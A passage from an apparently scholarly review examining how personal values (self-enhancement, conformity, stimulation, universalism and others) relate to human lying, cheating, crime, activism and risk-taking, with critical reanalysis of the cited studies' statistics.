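Workers who valued self-transcendence more did not lie less. The correlation was slightly positive (.10) and not significant. Those who valued openness to change more did lie less, but this link was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had expected no link with openness. They later suggested that people who value openness enjoy challenges and that cheating spoils a challenge, but stating where one lives is not much of a challenge.

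Feldman and colleagues describe the correlations with lying as weaker than those with attitudes and explain that broad values predict a single act poorly. But the gap arises because the .31 for attitudes is corrected for measurement error, while the .20 for lying is not. The uncorrected correlations with attitudes were .21 for self-enhancement and −.18 for conservation, so in this small sample at least, these values predicted lying about as well as they predicted attitudes.

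The researchers recruited only Indian workers because only they had lied about their location in a pilot test. This made liars easier to find but limits what the result shows about people elsewhere. In two small pilot tests, 72 students in Hong Kong could cheat on a different task. The correlation with self-enhancement was higher (.38) than among the Indian workers, and the correlation with conservation was the same (−.20).

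### Signs of deception on Facebook

In the third study, the researchers analyzed status updates from 1,024 Facebook users who had completed a values survey and agreed to share their posts. The updates averaged about 4,600 words per person. The researchers used a program to count certain kinds of words and applied an equation that Newman and colleagues published in 2003. They treated a person's writing as more likely to be deceptive if it had fewer first-person pronouns, fewer third-person pronouns and fewer words such as "but" and "without", and more verbs of motion and more words expressing negative emotion.

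The resulting index correlated at .10 with self-enhancement, .08 with openness to change, −.07 with self-transcendence and −.09 with conservation. All four correlations are statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but the largest accounts for just 1% of the differences between people's scores. Gender predicted the index better than any group of values did (−.17, with women scoring lower).

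There is good reason to doubt that the index measures lying. In Newman and colleagues' tests, the equation told lies from truths with at most 67% accuracy, compared with 52% for human judges. Suppose that one status update in ten is deceptive and that the equation classifies 67% of both lies and truths correctly. Of the updates it flags, only 18% would then be lies:

(.10 × .67) / (.10 × .67 + .90 × .33) ≈ .18

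The researchers never checked whether any update was false. Someone who writes "Went to the airport, hate the traffic" leaves out the pronoun, uses a verb of motion and complains, and so looks deceptive even when telling the truth. People who value self-enhancement may simply write in a different style. The Facebook result is very weak support for a link between values and dishonesty, even though it comes from the study's largest sample of real-life behaviour.

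### Cheating among students

Better evidence on behaviour comes from classrooms. Pulfrey and Butera (2013), in *Why Neoliberal Values of Self-Enhancement Lead to Cheating in Higher Education*, studied students at an international management school in Switzerland. They gave 130 students ten minutes to draw six geometric figures without lifting the pencil or retracing a line, and told them that a ranked list of scores would go up in class. Three of the figures were impossible to draw under these rules, so anyone who claimed to have drawn one had cheated.

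About 12% of the students cheated, and those who gave self-enhancement more weight cheated more. Each extra point on the self-enhancement scale multiplied the expected number of false claims by about 2.7. Only about 16 students cheated, so the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.6. The analysis combined power and achievement, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

In a study of another 470 students, Pulfrey and Butera tried to explain how these values lead people to condone cheating. They proposed that students who value power and success study to win approval, which makes them want to outperform classmates, which in turn makes cheating seem acceptable. Each link was significant. In total, a one-point rise in self-enhancement went with a rise of .37 in condoning cheating, of which .15 ran through the proposed motives and .22 did not. Because the .22 was not significant,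 the researchers concluded that the motives explain the whole effect, even though the unexplained part is larger than the explained part. The Duisburg analysis of attitudes and violence has the same problem.

Their measure of condoning is also imprecise. One item reads "I can understand it if some students copy off others", and another is about whether some students probably get outside help with coursework. A student could agree with both because they are realistic about cheating, and still disapprove of it.

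An experiment with 502 students showed that the link between self-enhancement values and condoning cheating can change with the setting. Half read a speech, supposedly by a Nobel laureate in economics, praising ambition, wealth and success. The others read a matching speech praising equality, honesty and helping others. Students who put more weight on self-enhancement condoned cheating more after the first speech (b = .30) but not after the second (b = −.06). The change was modest, about 1% of the variation in answers, and the experiment measured opinions immediately after reading.

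A later experiment on actual cheating only partly reproduced the original result. In *Under Pressure to Achieve?*, Pulfrey, Vansteenkiste and Michou (2019) gave 164 students at a Swiss management school two sets of similar puzzles. They told some students to beat the others and some to improve on their own performance, using either controlling ("you must") or supportive ("you can") wording. About a third cheated, far more than in 2013.

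Self-enhancement did not predict cheating in general in this experiment. It predicted cheating on the first set only among students given supportive instructions to improve, and on the second set only among those given supportive instructions to compete. There was no such link in the group pressured to beat others, where it would be expected to be clearest because students in the 2013 test had competed for a place on a public list. Pressure may tempt people to cheat whatever their values. In the pressured group, 16 of 40 students cheated, compared with 8 of 40 given supportive instructions to improve. With about 40 students per group, though, the differences in the link between groups could also be due to chance.

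Values also predict how willing students say they are to cheat. In *The Role of Personal Values and Student Achievement in Academic Dishonesty*, Koscielniak and Bojanowska (2019) asked 219 Polish students to imagine an important exam they had not prepared for and to rate how far they would consider five ways of cheating. Students who valued power, hedonism and stimulation were more willing to cheat, and those who valued conformity and tradition were less willing. The correlations with universalism and benevolence were negative but not significant.

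Achievement was associated with willingness to cheat only among students with high grades, and security with less willingness only among those with low grades. But the researchers tested all ten values for such differences, and ten independent tests at the usual threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Still, a difference by grades might help explain why earlier studies disagreed about achievement. Students with high grades who value achievement may be willing to cheat to keep their rank, while weaker students who value it may want to earn their success.

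### Dice and coins

Psychologists often measure dishonesty with games of chance in which only the player knows the truth. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people in laboratories in Czechia and China to predict whether a die would show an odd or an even number. In one version of the game, players made the prediction in their heads, reported after the roll whether they had been right, and earned money for each prediction they reported as correct. Over ten rolls they reported an average of 5.84 correct predictions, whereas honest players would average 5.

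The participants also completed Schwartz's 19-value questionnaire and several personality scales. Of all these measures, only honesty-humility, a personality trait combining sincerity, fairness and modesty, predicted both cheating and choosing to play the version that allowed it. Its correlations were small, −.09 and −.13. The results for each value are in an online supplement, and the article's summary leaves open the possibility that some value predicted cheating but not the choice of version. But the summary gives no evidence that people who value power or achievement are more drawn to opportunities to cheat.

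Luck affects scores in this game so much that it can easily hide a real link. Honest players' scores over ten rolls would have a standard deviation of 1.58 from luck alone. The standard deviation of the reported scores was about 1.87, so roughly 70% of their variance could be luck. A true correlation of .20 between a value and cheating would therefore appear as about .11. A study with this sample size would detect a correlation of .11 about three times in four, so the lack of a clear result is mild evidence against a link as strong as the one in the two-cent study.

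Houdek and colleagues later ran a version with coins in which 1,001 people guessed two tosses. If everyone had been honest, about 25% would have reported guessing both correctly, but 44.5% did, which implies that about a quarter of the players were dishonest. The researchers did not measure values. A single round of this kind can estimate how many people in a group cheat but cannot identify them, so it needs a large sample to detect any link with values.

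### A victim, or only a rule

Self-transcendence went with disapproval of dishonesty but did not stop workers from lying about their country. Feldman and colleagues propose that self-transcendence restrains dishonesty when there is a clear victim, because it involves concern for others, while conservation restrains dishonesty that merely breaks a rule, because it involves obeying rules. The workers who claimed the bonus had no clear victim, since they took only two cents from a research budget.

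The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance in the small sample. With 135 people, a correlation of .10 is compatible with true values from about −.07 to .26, which excludes the −.16 correlation between self-transcendence and attitudes before correction. The Polish results are also consistent with the contrast. Copying in an exam breaks a rule without harming anyone in particular, and conformity and tradition restrained students from doing it, while universalism and benevolence had no detectable restraining effect.

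The attitude data are harder to reconcile with the proposal. Almost everyone in the pooled samples judged acts such as dodging fares, cheating on taxes and claiming undeserved benefits. These acts harm governments, companies and the public but have no visible victim, so self-transcendence should have mattered much less than conservation. Yet the two correlations were nearly equal, at −.25 and −.26. Universalism had a stronger link than benevolence, which suggests revising the proposal to allow that people who value universalism may see a cheated public as a victim, even when they can't identify a particular person who lost money.

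Other self-reports also fail to show that harming people and breaking rules relate to separate values. Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021), in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, asked 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal which of a list of acts they had committed. The answers formed three kinds of misconduct: transgressions against other people, antisocial acts and secret transgressions. All three were related both to the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement and to the contrast between openness and conservation, particularly between hedonism and conformity. If the values were separate, transgressions against people should have been related mainly to the first contrast.

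Feldman and colleagues never varied the victim alone. Their tasks also differed in payment, country, privacy and the kind of lie, and any of these could explain why self-transcendence mattered in one task but not another. A direct test would offer people the same money for the same lie and randomly assign the loss to an institution or a named participant. If the explanation is right, self-transcendence should predict honesty much better when a person stands to lose.

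### A lie to protect a friend

Suppose a student tells a teacher that a friend was ill on the day of an exam, when the friend had overslept. The lie breaks a rule but has no obvious victim, so under the victim-or-rule explanation, conservation should discourage it and self-transcendence should have little effect. But the truth would hurt the friend, so benevolence gives the student a reason to lie, while universalism gives a reason not to, because it calls for fairness to everyone, including the students who took the exam on time. A single self-transcendence score, which combines these two values, could show no link to such lies because their effects cancel out.

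The researchers recognised this weakness, noting that benevolence might not stop someone from stealing to help a sick friend. The closest evidence comes from *The Good Cheat* (Pulfrey, Durussel and Butera, 2018), in which management students were asked how acceptable it is to cheat together, for example by sharing homework answers or getting information from friends who have already taken a test. Before answering, they read a lecture describing society as competitive, one describing it as cooperative, or nothing. Students who valued benevolence more found cheating together more acceptable, but only if they had read the competitive lecture, and this result depends on about 30 students. Benevolence did not predict acceptance of cheating on one's own, such as copying from the web.

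In a second study, 82 students read a story about cheating in an exam. Those who valued benevolence more were more willing to excuse a group of friends who cheated than a student who cheated alone. The difference was clearest when the friends copied from other students, so loyalty made people more tolerant of cheating that exploited outsiders. Only about 20 students read each version of the story.

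A third study, of 321 students, used the finer division of Schwartz's values, which separates being a dependable friend from caring for the welfare of people close to one. Students who valued dependability more were more accepting of cheating with others, but only if they also valued power highly. Caring showed no such pattern. Across all the students, dependability on its own was barely correlated with acceptance (.08).

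In the last study, Pulfrey and colleagues gave the impossible puzzles to 45 pairs of students. Six of the 24 pairs who knew each other cheated, compared with one of the 21 pairs of strangers. A simple exact test shows that a gap this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, although the researchers' more elaborate model makes the difference look far more certain. Among pairs who knew each other, those who valued power more cheated more. Only one pair of strangers cheated, too few for a useful comparison on this point. The study also tested familiarity, not benevolence, as a cause of cheating, so it is still unclear whether people who value benevolence lie more for their friends.

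## Rule-breaking and crime: when conformity restrains and when principle overrides it

Much rule-breaking happens in the open. Someone who smokes under a no-smoking sign or marches down a street the police have closed breaks a rule without deceiving anyone. Other acts, such as tax evasion, are both dishonest and unlawful.

Breaking a rule also doesn't always harm anyone. Drunk driving endangers other people's lives, but a pupil who ignores a school's ban on coloured shoelaces breaks a rule without putting anyone at risk.

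Conformity, tradition and security should restrain both the driver and the pupil, because people who hold these values have reasons to keep a rule whatever its purpose. People who value conformity want to avoid trouble with whoever enforces the rule. People who value tradition respect long-standing arrangements, and many laws codify older customs. People who value security want an orderly society and have reason to fear punishment. People who value universalism or benevolence have reason to obey a rule only if it protects someone, and reason to disobey one that does harm.

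Values should also matter more for some rules than for others. Borg and Hermann (2021) use the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between coordination norms and cooperation norms in *Die Verortung von Corona-bezogenen Einstellungen, Compliance und Ängsten im Werteraum*, a German article on values and the Covid pandemic. Driving on the right is a coordination norm, since nobody gains by driving on the other side. Wearing a mask on a bus is a cooperation norm, because each passenger would be more comfortable without one. Borg and Hermann count most criminal laws as cooperation norms. People can often gain by breaking such a law, so those who put their own interests first have the most reason to do it.

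### Tax evasion, insurance fraud and bribery

*Basic human values and white-collar crime* (Goossen, Johansson Sevä and Larsson, 2016) provides the clearest European evidence on crimes committed for money. It pooled survey data from 14 countries and compared people's values with whether they had evaded tax, committed insurance fraud or been involved in bribery. It used seven value scores instead of ten, partly because it combined universalism with benevolence and power with achievement.

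People who scored higher on universalism and benevolence were less likely to have committed each of the three crimes (tax evasion, insurance fraud and bribery), while those who scored higher on power and achievement, or on stimulation, were more likely to have committed each. Most of the seven scores were related to crime in the expected direction, but the pattern was less clear for bribery than for the other two crimes.

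So concern for others went with less crime of all three kinds, while the values that should restrain any rule-breaking were less consistently linked to crime. Two features of bribery may explain the inconsistency. A bribe involves two people, and sometimes the official asks for it. Where such payments are customary, a driver who hands over money at a checkpoint is doing what others expect, so conformity no longer favours obeying the law. Many people also never get the chance to bribe anyone, and weaker links are harder to detect when there are few cases.

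The results for tax and insurance also fit the idea that people who value universalism see the public as a victim when it is cheated. Most earlier support for that idea came from opinions about cheating, whereas the people in these surveys reported what they had done.

Microanomie is a criminological theory that links crime to an excess of self-enhancing over self-transcending values. In the exploratory survey reported in *Microanomie as an explanation of tax fraud* (Ganon and Donegan, 2010), people with such an excess were the most likely to have hidden income from the tax authorities. But the excess can come from caring a lot about success or from caring little about other people, and a score based on the gap doesn't show which.

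### Everyday delinquency

Criminologists use "delinquency" for law-breaking in general, much of it petty and much of it by young people. Borg, Hermann and Bilsky (2017), in *A closer look at personal values and delinquency*, analysed two representative German surveys that covered people's own offences, their attitudes to delinquency and the risks they saw in it. One of the eleven values they measured was peace of mind, which includes having a clear conscience. People who valued hedonism and stimulation were the most inclined to delinquency, and those who valued tradition, conformity and peace of mind were the least.

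This pattern fits the value circle much better than the one for violence in Duisburg did. With ten evenly spaced values, tradition is directly opposite hedonism, and conformity is directly opposite stimulation. The highest and lowest correlations are therefore on opposite sides of the circle, as they would be if correlations rose and fell smoothly once around it. A single motive could explain this, namely that people want pleasure and excitement now and rules get in the way. Power was not among the best predictors, so everyday offending may have less to do with dominance than violence does.

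Borg and Hermann cite twelve earlier works, the oldest from 1963, for the view that people who value tradition, conformity and religion tend to respect the law, while people who value stimulation or hedonism tend not to. Hermann wrote or co-wrote three of them, so the twelve are not fully independent.

Offenders and law-abiding people seem to organise their values in the same way. Bilsky, Borg and Hermann, in *Utilizing personal values to explain people's attitudes towards legal norms*, used four studies of community crime prevention to compare how far delinquents and non-delinquents accept legal norms. The ten values formed the same circle in both groups, and their correlations with acceptance rose and fell around the circle as expected. Values predicted acceptance better among delinquents, and the correlations were highest among those who had committed many kinds of offence.

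Offenders probably disagree more among themselves about accepting the law than other people do, which would raise the correlations even if values influenced both groups equally. If nearly all law-abiding people say that they accept the law, their answers leave little variation for values to predict.

Age complicates all of these results. Bilsky and colleagues found that adjusting for age changed the pattern of correlations, while gender made no difference. In Borg and Hermann's survey in Mannheim, Germany, older people valued tradition, conformity and security more than younger people did, valued stimulation and hedonism less, and took breaches of the law more seriously. Age may therefore explain some of the link between hedonism and delinquency, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, at least for attitudes. Borg and Hermann drew a map on which closely related answers lie near each other,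 and removing the influence of age left the map almost unchanged (the positions correlated at .95).

### A review of 305 studies, and two figures from one

Gubbels, Assink and van der Put (2023), in *Protective Factors for Antisocial Behavior in Youth*, combined 305 studies with 494,638 participants aged 12 to 30. They sorted 1,850 results into 77 groups of similar factors and estimated each group's average correlation with antisocial behaviour. The strongest correlation was for "conservativeness", their name for valuing tradition, conformity and security (−.40), followed by self-transcendence (−.38).

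These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from a single study that contributed six correlations. The other 304 studies contributed no data to either figure. A single-study estimate that ranks first out of 77 is also likely to be too high, because chance probably helped to put it there.

| Protective factor | Average r | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conservativeness | −.40 | 1 |
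| Self-transcendence | −.38 | 1 |
| Prosocial values or behaviours | −.23 | 25 |
| Parental control | −.20 | 36 |
| Self-control | −.19 | 29 |
| Religiousness | −.09 | 31 |

The factors with 25 or more studies are a better guide to what is plausible. Of these, "prosocial values or behaviours" is the closest to self-transcendence, though it also includes disapproval of delinquency. Its correlation is a little over half as large. Religiousness, which overlaps with tradition, has a correlation of only −.09.

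The review's selection rules also limit what it can show about values. Gubbels and colleagues included a factor only if the original researchers expected it to be protective, so power and stimulation could not appear as risk factors. They included only studies from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, which ruled out the Israeli school studies, and excluded white-collar crime and aggression at work. The outcome they studied ranges from lying and bullying to assault, so even a well-supported figure would not measure rule-breaking alone.

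### Pandemic rules

Covid restrictions offer an unusual test because the rules were new, so people had little reason to obey them out of custom. In 2020, between the first two waves of infection, Borg and Hermann surveyed 5,214 residents of Mannheim aged 14 and over. They asked whether people would obey a curfew if infections rose sharply again, and how bad it is to break various rules, including dodging a fare, evading tax, hitting someone and boarding a bus without a mask.

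People who valued security, conformity and peace of mind were more willing to obey the curfew, and those who valued power, achievement, stimulation and hedonism were less willing. Respondents who took ordinary offences seriously also took breaches of the Covid rules seriously. This supports the idea that some people respect rules as such, whatever their purpose and however new they are. But people who valued conservation were also more afraid of catching the virus, so they may have been protecting themselves as much as respecting the government.

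The links were probably modest, since the average correlation across all the answers on the map was .15, ignoring the sign. Belief that the restrictions worked correlated at .34 with willingness to obey them. Willingness rose steeply between people who thought the restrictions useless and people who thought them somewhat effective, then levelled off. People's opinion of a particular rule can therefore matter at least as much as their general values.

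People who say they would obey an imaginary curfew also might not obey a real one. In a study by Habermann and colleagues, cited by Borg and Hermann, about 80% of students considered distancing and the closure of bars and leisure venues appropriate, but about half said that they did not keep to the measures themselves. Only 16% of the people who received the online questionnaire in Mannheim, and 33% of those who received the postal one, took part. People who ignore official requests were presumably less likely to answer a questionnaire from the city.

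The conformity score is also problematic because it consisted of one item, about respecting law and order. Relating it to obeying a curfew is close to asking the same question twice. The researchers had dropped a second item, about doing what others do, because it correlated at −.15 with the first. People in Mannheim who wanted to do what others do were slightly less likely to value law and order, and more likely to value being tough, clever and assertive.

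### Political activism

Some people break rules because they think the rules, or the policies behind them, are wrong. The closest large-scale evidence is on political activism. In *Personal values and political activism*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) first analysed representative samples totalling 35,116 people in 20 countries. They counted how many of ten political acts each person had done in the past year. Nine were lawful, such as contacting a politician, signing a petition or boycotting a product, and the tenth was taking part in illegal protest.

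Activism correlated positively with openness to change (.18) and self-transcendence (.12), negatively with conservation (−.22), and not at all with self-enhancement (.00). But signing one petition counts the same as joining one illegal blockade, so these correlations mostly reflect lawful political activity.

In a second study, with 7,773 adults in 14 countries, the researchers divided the values more finely. This time, all the political acts on the list were legal.

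| Value | Correlation with political activism |
|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | .16 |
| Universalism: concern for people | .12 |
| Stimulation | .11 |
| Benevolence | .08 |
| Universalism: nature | .07 |
| Self-direction: action | .06 |
| Power | .02 (not significant) |
| Hedonism | .00 |
| Achievement: showing success | −.01 |
| Achievement: ambition | −.02 |
| National security | −.08 |
| Humility | −.08 |
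| Tradition | −.09 |
| Personal security | −.15 |
| Conformity | −.17 |

Conformity has the most negative correlation even though every act on the list was legal. It seems to hold people back from upsetting others or challenging how things are, whether or not that means breaking the law, so it may discourage someone from joining a lawful march as well as from shoplifting.

The link between security values and activism also depends on the cause. People who cared more about national security engaged in less activism on average, but in slightly more in the United States (.09). Vecchione and colleagues suggest that fear of terrorism had made security a central political issue there. If so, valuing security usually makes people cautious but can move them to act when they think their security is threatened.

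The evidence that people who value universalism are more willing to break the law for a cause is only indirect. The researchers separated conventional activism, such as donating money or contacting officials, from unconventional activism, such as protests and petitions. Values were generally more closely related to the unconventional kind, and people who valued power or tradition tended to do less of it. Unlawful protest is also unconventional, and probably attracts people with similar values. It may also attract people who enjoy the danger, since stimulation correlates with activism almost as strongly as concern for people does.

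On values alone, activists and petty offenders look surprisingly alike. Suppose that both behaviours follow a cosine wave around ten evenly spaced values, with delinquency highest halfway between hedonism and stimulation, and activism highest at self-direction. The two peaks are then 54° apart, and the two sets of ten correlations would themselves correlate at

cos 54° ≈ .59

Delinquents and activists would both tend to value stimulation and care little for conformity, but hedonism and universalism help to distinguish them. Hedonism is one of the best predictors of delinquency but has no link with activism, while universalism is associated with activism but, on this idealised wave, has no link with delinquency. Researchers who counted unlawful protest and petty theft in one rule-breaking score could easily miss this difference and conclude only that valuing stimulation is associated with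 rule-breaking.

### Breaking a rule without doing harm, and the reverse

Suppose a city bans giving out food in its parks, and a volunteer keeps serving soup to homeless people there. The volunteer breaks the law openly and repeatedly but endangers nobody. Benevolence and universalism both favour serving the soup, while conformity favours obeying the ban.

Suppose a government persecutes a minority and orders local officials to hand over a list of its members' addresses. A clerk who sends the list obeys the law but puts lives at risk. Conformity gives the clerk a reason to comply, and security may add another, since refusing is dangerous. Universalism is the value most clearly opposed to sending the list.

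A survey of delinquency would count the volunteer as an offender and the clerk as law-abiding, because such surveys ask about illegal acts. They don't record the harm people do by obeying, so they may make conformity look safer than it is. Gubbels and colleagues describe antisocial behaviour more broadly, as violating social norms, the law or the rights of others. That description fits both the clerk, who violates people's rights while staying within the law, and the volunteer, who breaks a law but violates nobody's rights.

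In ordinary life the two measures agree more often than these cases suggest, because laws forbid most serious violence and theft. Someone who obeys the law out of conformity therefore also avoids harming people. In Duisburg, tradition and conformity together were related to less violence almost as strongly as universalism was. The difference should show up when the people someone defers to want something harmful.

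People who value conformity may follow friends as well as officials. Gubbels and colleagues found less antisocial behaviour among young people whose friends avoided or disapproved of it (r = −.24, from 15 studies). A teenager who cares about fitting in could follow law-abiding friends or delinquent ones, and a conformity score does not show which kind they have.

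## Risk-taking: stimulation and hedonism against security

A climber on an icy ridge and a driver overtaking on a blind bend both risk serious injury when they could choose something safer. The climber mainly endangers herself, while the driver also endangers oncoming traffic. Social approval is a separate matter. Many people admire mountaineers, who risk their lives, and entrepreneurs, who risk their savings, but few admire heavy drinkers, who also mainly endanger themselves.

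Danger is often part of what makes an activity exciting, so it can attract people who value stimulation. People who value hedonism usually put up with danger for the sake of pleasure, as when someone has a fourth drink or sunbathes without sunscreen. Hedonism should therefore be more strongly linked to pleasant risks than to frightening ones. People who value security have reason to avoid both. Power and universalism have no obvious bearing on risks that affect only the person taking them, but they should matter when someone else could get hurt.

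### Schoolchildren in The Bahamas

In *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2007) surveyed 785 sixth-graders (average age 10.5) in nine government schools. The children completed a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and reported whether in the past six months they had fought with a friend, drunk alcohol, smoked, carried or sold drugs, used drugs, carried a weapon or had sex. Nearly half (47%) had done at least one of these.

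The researchers compared these children with those who had done none of the seven. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that children who scored higher on a group of values were more likely to report a problem behaviour.

| Group of values | Odds ratio, boys | Odds ratio, girls |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 1.38 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Openness to change | 0.98 (not significant) | 1.34 |
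| Self-transcendence | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Conservation | 0.84 (not significant) | 0.74 |

There is only thin evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that boys and girls misbehave for different reasons. A rough check from the published confidence intervals shows that the difference between boys and girls is well within what chance could produce for conservation, and only just beyond it for self-enhancement and openness.

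The results also can't show which values go with which behaviour, because the researchers merged all seven behaviours. Fighting and drinking account for 454 of the 531 "yes" answers. Only ten children had had sex and nine had used illegal drugs, so we can learn almost nothing about either from the odds ratios. Fighting is aggression, and 42% of the boys had fought, which may be why self-enhancement mattered for them. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* (2010) criticises research on young people's values for merging sex, violence and substance use in this way.

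*Latent class analysis of risk behaviors among Bahamian young adolescents* (Cole and colleagues, 2007) treated the behaviours separately, using data from 689 Bahamian children, probably many of the same ones. A statistical method grouped the children by their pattern of answers. Most (89.4%) took few risks. A second group (7.8%) reported drug use and delinquency, and a third (2.8%, or about 19 children) reported sexual risks. The low-risk children gave more weight to benevolence, universalism, conformity, tradition and security. The paper reported no such difference for stimulation or hedonism.

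So at about age ten, the values that restrain children seem to matter more than the values that would be expected to attract them to risk. Sensation seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences, did not significantly predict problem behaviour in Liu and colleagues' study either, although their four questions measured it rather imprecisely.

Values may also matter less as children grow up. In *Adolescent Risk Behaviors* (2015), Koci followed Bahamian pupils from grade 6 to grade 12. Their friends' risky behaviour, risky behaviour in their neighbourhood, and gender significantly predicted which of four risk groups they ended up in, but their values did not, as Koci had expected they would.

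### Alcohol

Drinking is the risk with the most evidence on values. *The Link Between Personal Values and Frequency of Drinking* (Rudnev and Vauclair, 2018) collected ten earlier studies of values and alcohol. Their results are counted below for each value.

| Value | Studies linking it to more drinking | To less drinking | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Hedonism | 6 | 0 | 4 |
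| Self-direction | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Power | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Achievement | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Benevolence | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Universalism | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tradition | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Conformity | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Security | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Such a count ignores the size of each link and gives a study of 131 students the same weight as a national survey of 3,210 South Africans. The studies also measured different things, such as binge drinking, attitudes to alcohol and the number of brands a person had tried, and two used a list of values other than Schwartz's. Still, no study linked stimulation or hedonism to less drinking, and none linked a conservation value to more drinking.

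Rudnev and Vauclair analysed how often 37,121 people in 21 European countries drank. They scored each person on openness to change, including hedonism, minus conservation. Within countries, this score correlated with drinking frequency at .15 on average. When they examined the ten values separately, hedonism and self-direction stood out on the openness side, which fits a habit that people find pleasant but not especially thrilling.

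Frequency is a poor measure of danger, though, because a person who has a glass of wine every evening scores higher than one who gets very drunk once a month. The researchers point out that older people tend to drink more often than younger people but in smaller amounts.

*Athlete's Personal Values and the Likelihood of Alcohol Use and Heavy Drinking* (Corti, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring danger. It surveyed 914 Argentine athletes aged 11 to 19 about heavy drinking, defined as four or more drinks for girls, or five or more for boys, within three or four hours. Athletes who valued security or conformity were less likely to drink this much at all. Of the ten values, only hedonism predicted heavy drinking at least once a week. Stimulation predicted drinking alcohol at least twice a month, but power and achievement did not.

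### Passwords, bets and skydiving

In *Personal Values and Cyber Risk-Taking*, Weinstein, Roccas and Gandal (2020) covered a much wider range of risks. They asked 259 Israeli students, three quarters of them women, how likely they would be to do 30 risky things from a standard scale that covers health, money, recreation, ethics and social life. Examples include having unprotected sex, betting a day's income on a poker game and skydiving. They also asked about six cyber risks, such as giving someone a password or downloading free anti-virus software from an unknown source.

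| Value | Correlation with general risk-taking | Correlation with cyber risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Power | −.01 | .08 |
| Achievement | .20 | .17 |
| Hedonism | .15 | .22 |
| Stimulation | .41 | .22 |
| Self-direction | .37 | .17 |
| Universalism | .11 | .05 |
| Benevolence | .03 | −.02 |
| Tradition | −.33 | −.22 |
| Conformity | −.29 | −.22 |
| Security | −.38 | −.24 |

Stimulation and security are at opposite extremes in both columns, as one would expect from their motives. The short questionnaire used here left out the item "daring", so the high figure for stimulation does not come directly from asking the same question twice. Hedonism is only weakly related to general risk-taking, but it is as closely related to cyber risks as stimulation is, perhaps because cyber risks offer convenience or free films more than excitement.

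In the first column, self-direction is related to risk-taking nearly as strongly as stimulation is. This seems to be partly because of the behaviours included in the scale. The social items include disagreeing with an authority figure and choosing an enjoyable career over a secure one. Someone who values independence might well do both without liking danger. Other items, such as passing off someone else's work as one's own, are dishonest.

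The ten correlations probably use centred scores, although the researchers don't say so. Openness to change as a group correlated at only .23 with general risk-taking, lower than either of its two parts, which would be impossible if all three figures used the same kind of score. The main result does not depend on which kind was used. In regressions that adjusted for age, gender and two personality traits, people who valued openness to change were more willing to take both general and cyber risks, and people who valued conservation were less willing.

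These are stated intentions, and nobody observed the students gambling or sharing passwords. But the order of the ten values was similar for every kind of risk. The pattern for cyber risks had a rank correlation of .90 with the pattern for financial risks and .98 with the pattern for health risks, which include unprotected sex. Weinstein and colleagues also cite a study by Goodwin and colleagues of adolescents in Russia, Georgia and Ukraine that linked openness to change to risky sexual behaviour. For business risk they cite work by Griffin and colleagues on corporate investment, but that work compares countries rather than individuals, and it uses individualism and uncertainty avoidance, which belong to a different model of values.

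### On the road and at work

Stimulation matters less in dangerous driving, which puts other people at risk. Austers, Renge and Muzikante (2012), in *Predicting Traffic Accident Rates*, surveyed 530 Latvian drivers through a motoring website. They separated deliberate violations, such as ignoring a speed limit late at night, from unintentional errors and lapses. Age and gender explained 13% of the variation in violations, and values explained another 9%.

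Drivers who valued self-enhancement committed more violations (β = .18), and those who valued conservation committed fewer (β = −.22). β is the strength of a link after adjusting for the other predictors, on a scale similar to r. Openness to change correlated with violations at .17, but after adjustment the link was weaker and not significant (β = .07).

The step from violations to accidents is small. Violations predicted whether a driver had been in an accident in the past three years with a β of .16, so the path from self-enhancement to accidents has a strength of about

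.18 × .16 ≈ .03

A link that weak has no practical use for picking out drivers who will crash.

Other research suggests that power is the part of self-enhancement that predicts dangerous driving. According to *Prediction for driving behaviour in connection*, Inese Muzikante's doctoral thesis found that power predicted violations better than any other value, while stimulation did not predict risky driving. *Understanding driving vengeance from the scope of basic individual values* (2024), a survey of 226 people, found that those who valued dominance and achievement were more vengeful on the road, while those who valued obeying rules were less so. Dangerous driving therefore seems to be as closely related to aggression as to thrill-seeking.

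Researchers can use a driving simulator to check whether people drive as they say they do. In *Driving simulator study of text messaging and phone conversations* (Austers, Muzikante and Cinks, 2025), 62 Latvian drivers read text messages that praised or insulted their driving, and then took a phone call. Drivers who valued power reported more violations (a correlation of .34), and those who valued universalism reported fewer (−.32). Drivers who valued power also drove faster after the praise (.34), and those who valued security drove more slowly after the insult (−.26). But the researchers compared three values with ten measures of speed and lane position, and only three of the 30 correlations were significant. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce three or more significant correlations about 19% of the time. The simulator results add little to the self-reports, and the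 researchers did not measure stimulation or hedonism.

*The relationship of Value dimensions in Turk Society with fatalistic tendencies* (2024) relates values in Türkiye to fatalism, risk perception and safety performance at work. A worker who believes that fate decides accidents may see little reason to wear a harness. If people who value tradition are more often fatalistic, tradition might protect them less at work than its links with drinking and general risk-taking suggest.

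### Hedonism without stimulation

People who value hedonism tend to value stimulation too, so a link between hedonism and harm to others could be due to stimulation. Most of these studies cannot separate the two. Liu and colleagues appear to have counted the hedonism questions in both self-enhancement and openness to change, and Corti and colleagues tested each value in a separate model.

Published correlations allow a rough estimate. If hedonism correlates with a behaviour at r₁, stimulation correlates with it at r₂, and the two values correlate with each other at c, then the link that remains for hedonism after adjusting for stimulation is

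β = (r₁ − c × r₂) / (1 − c²)

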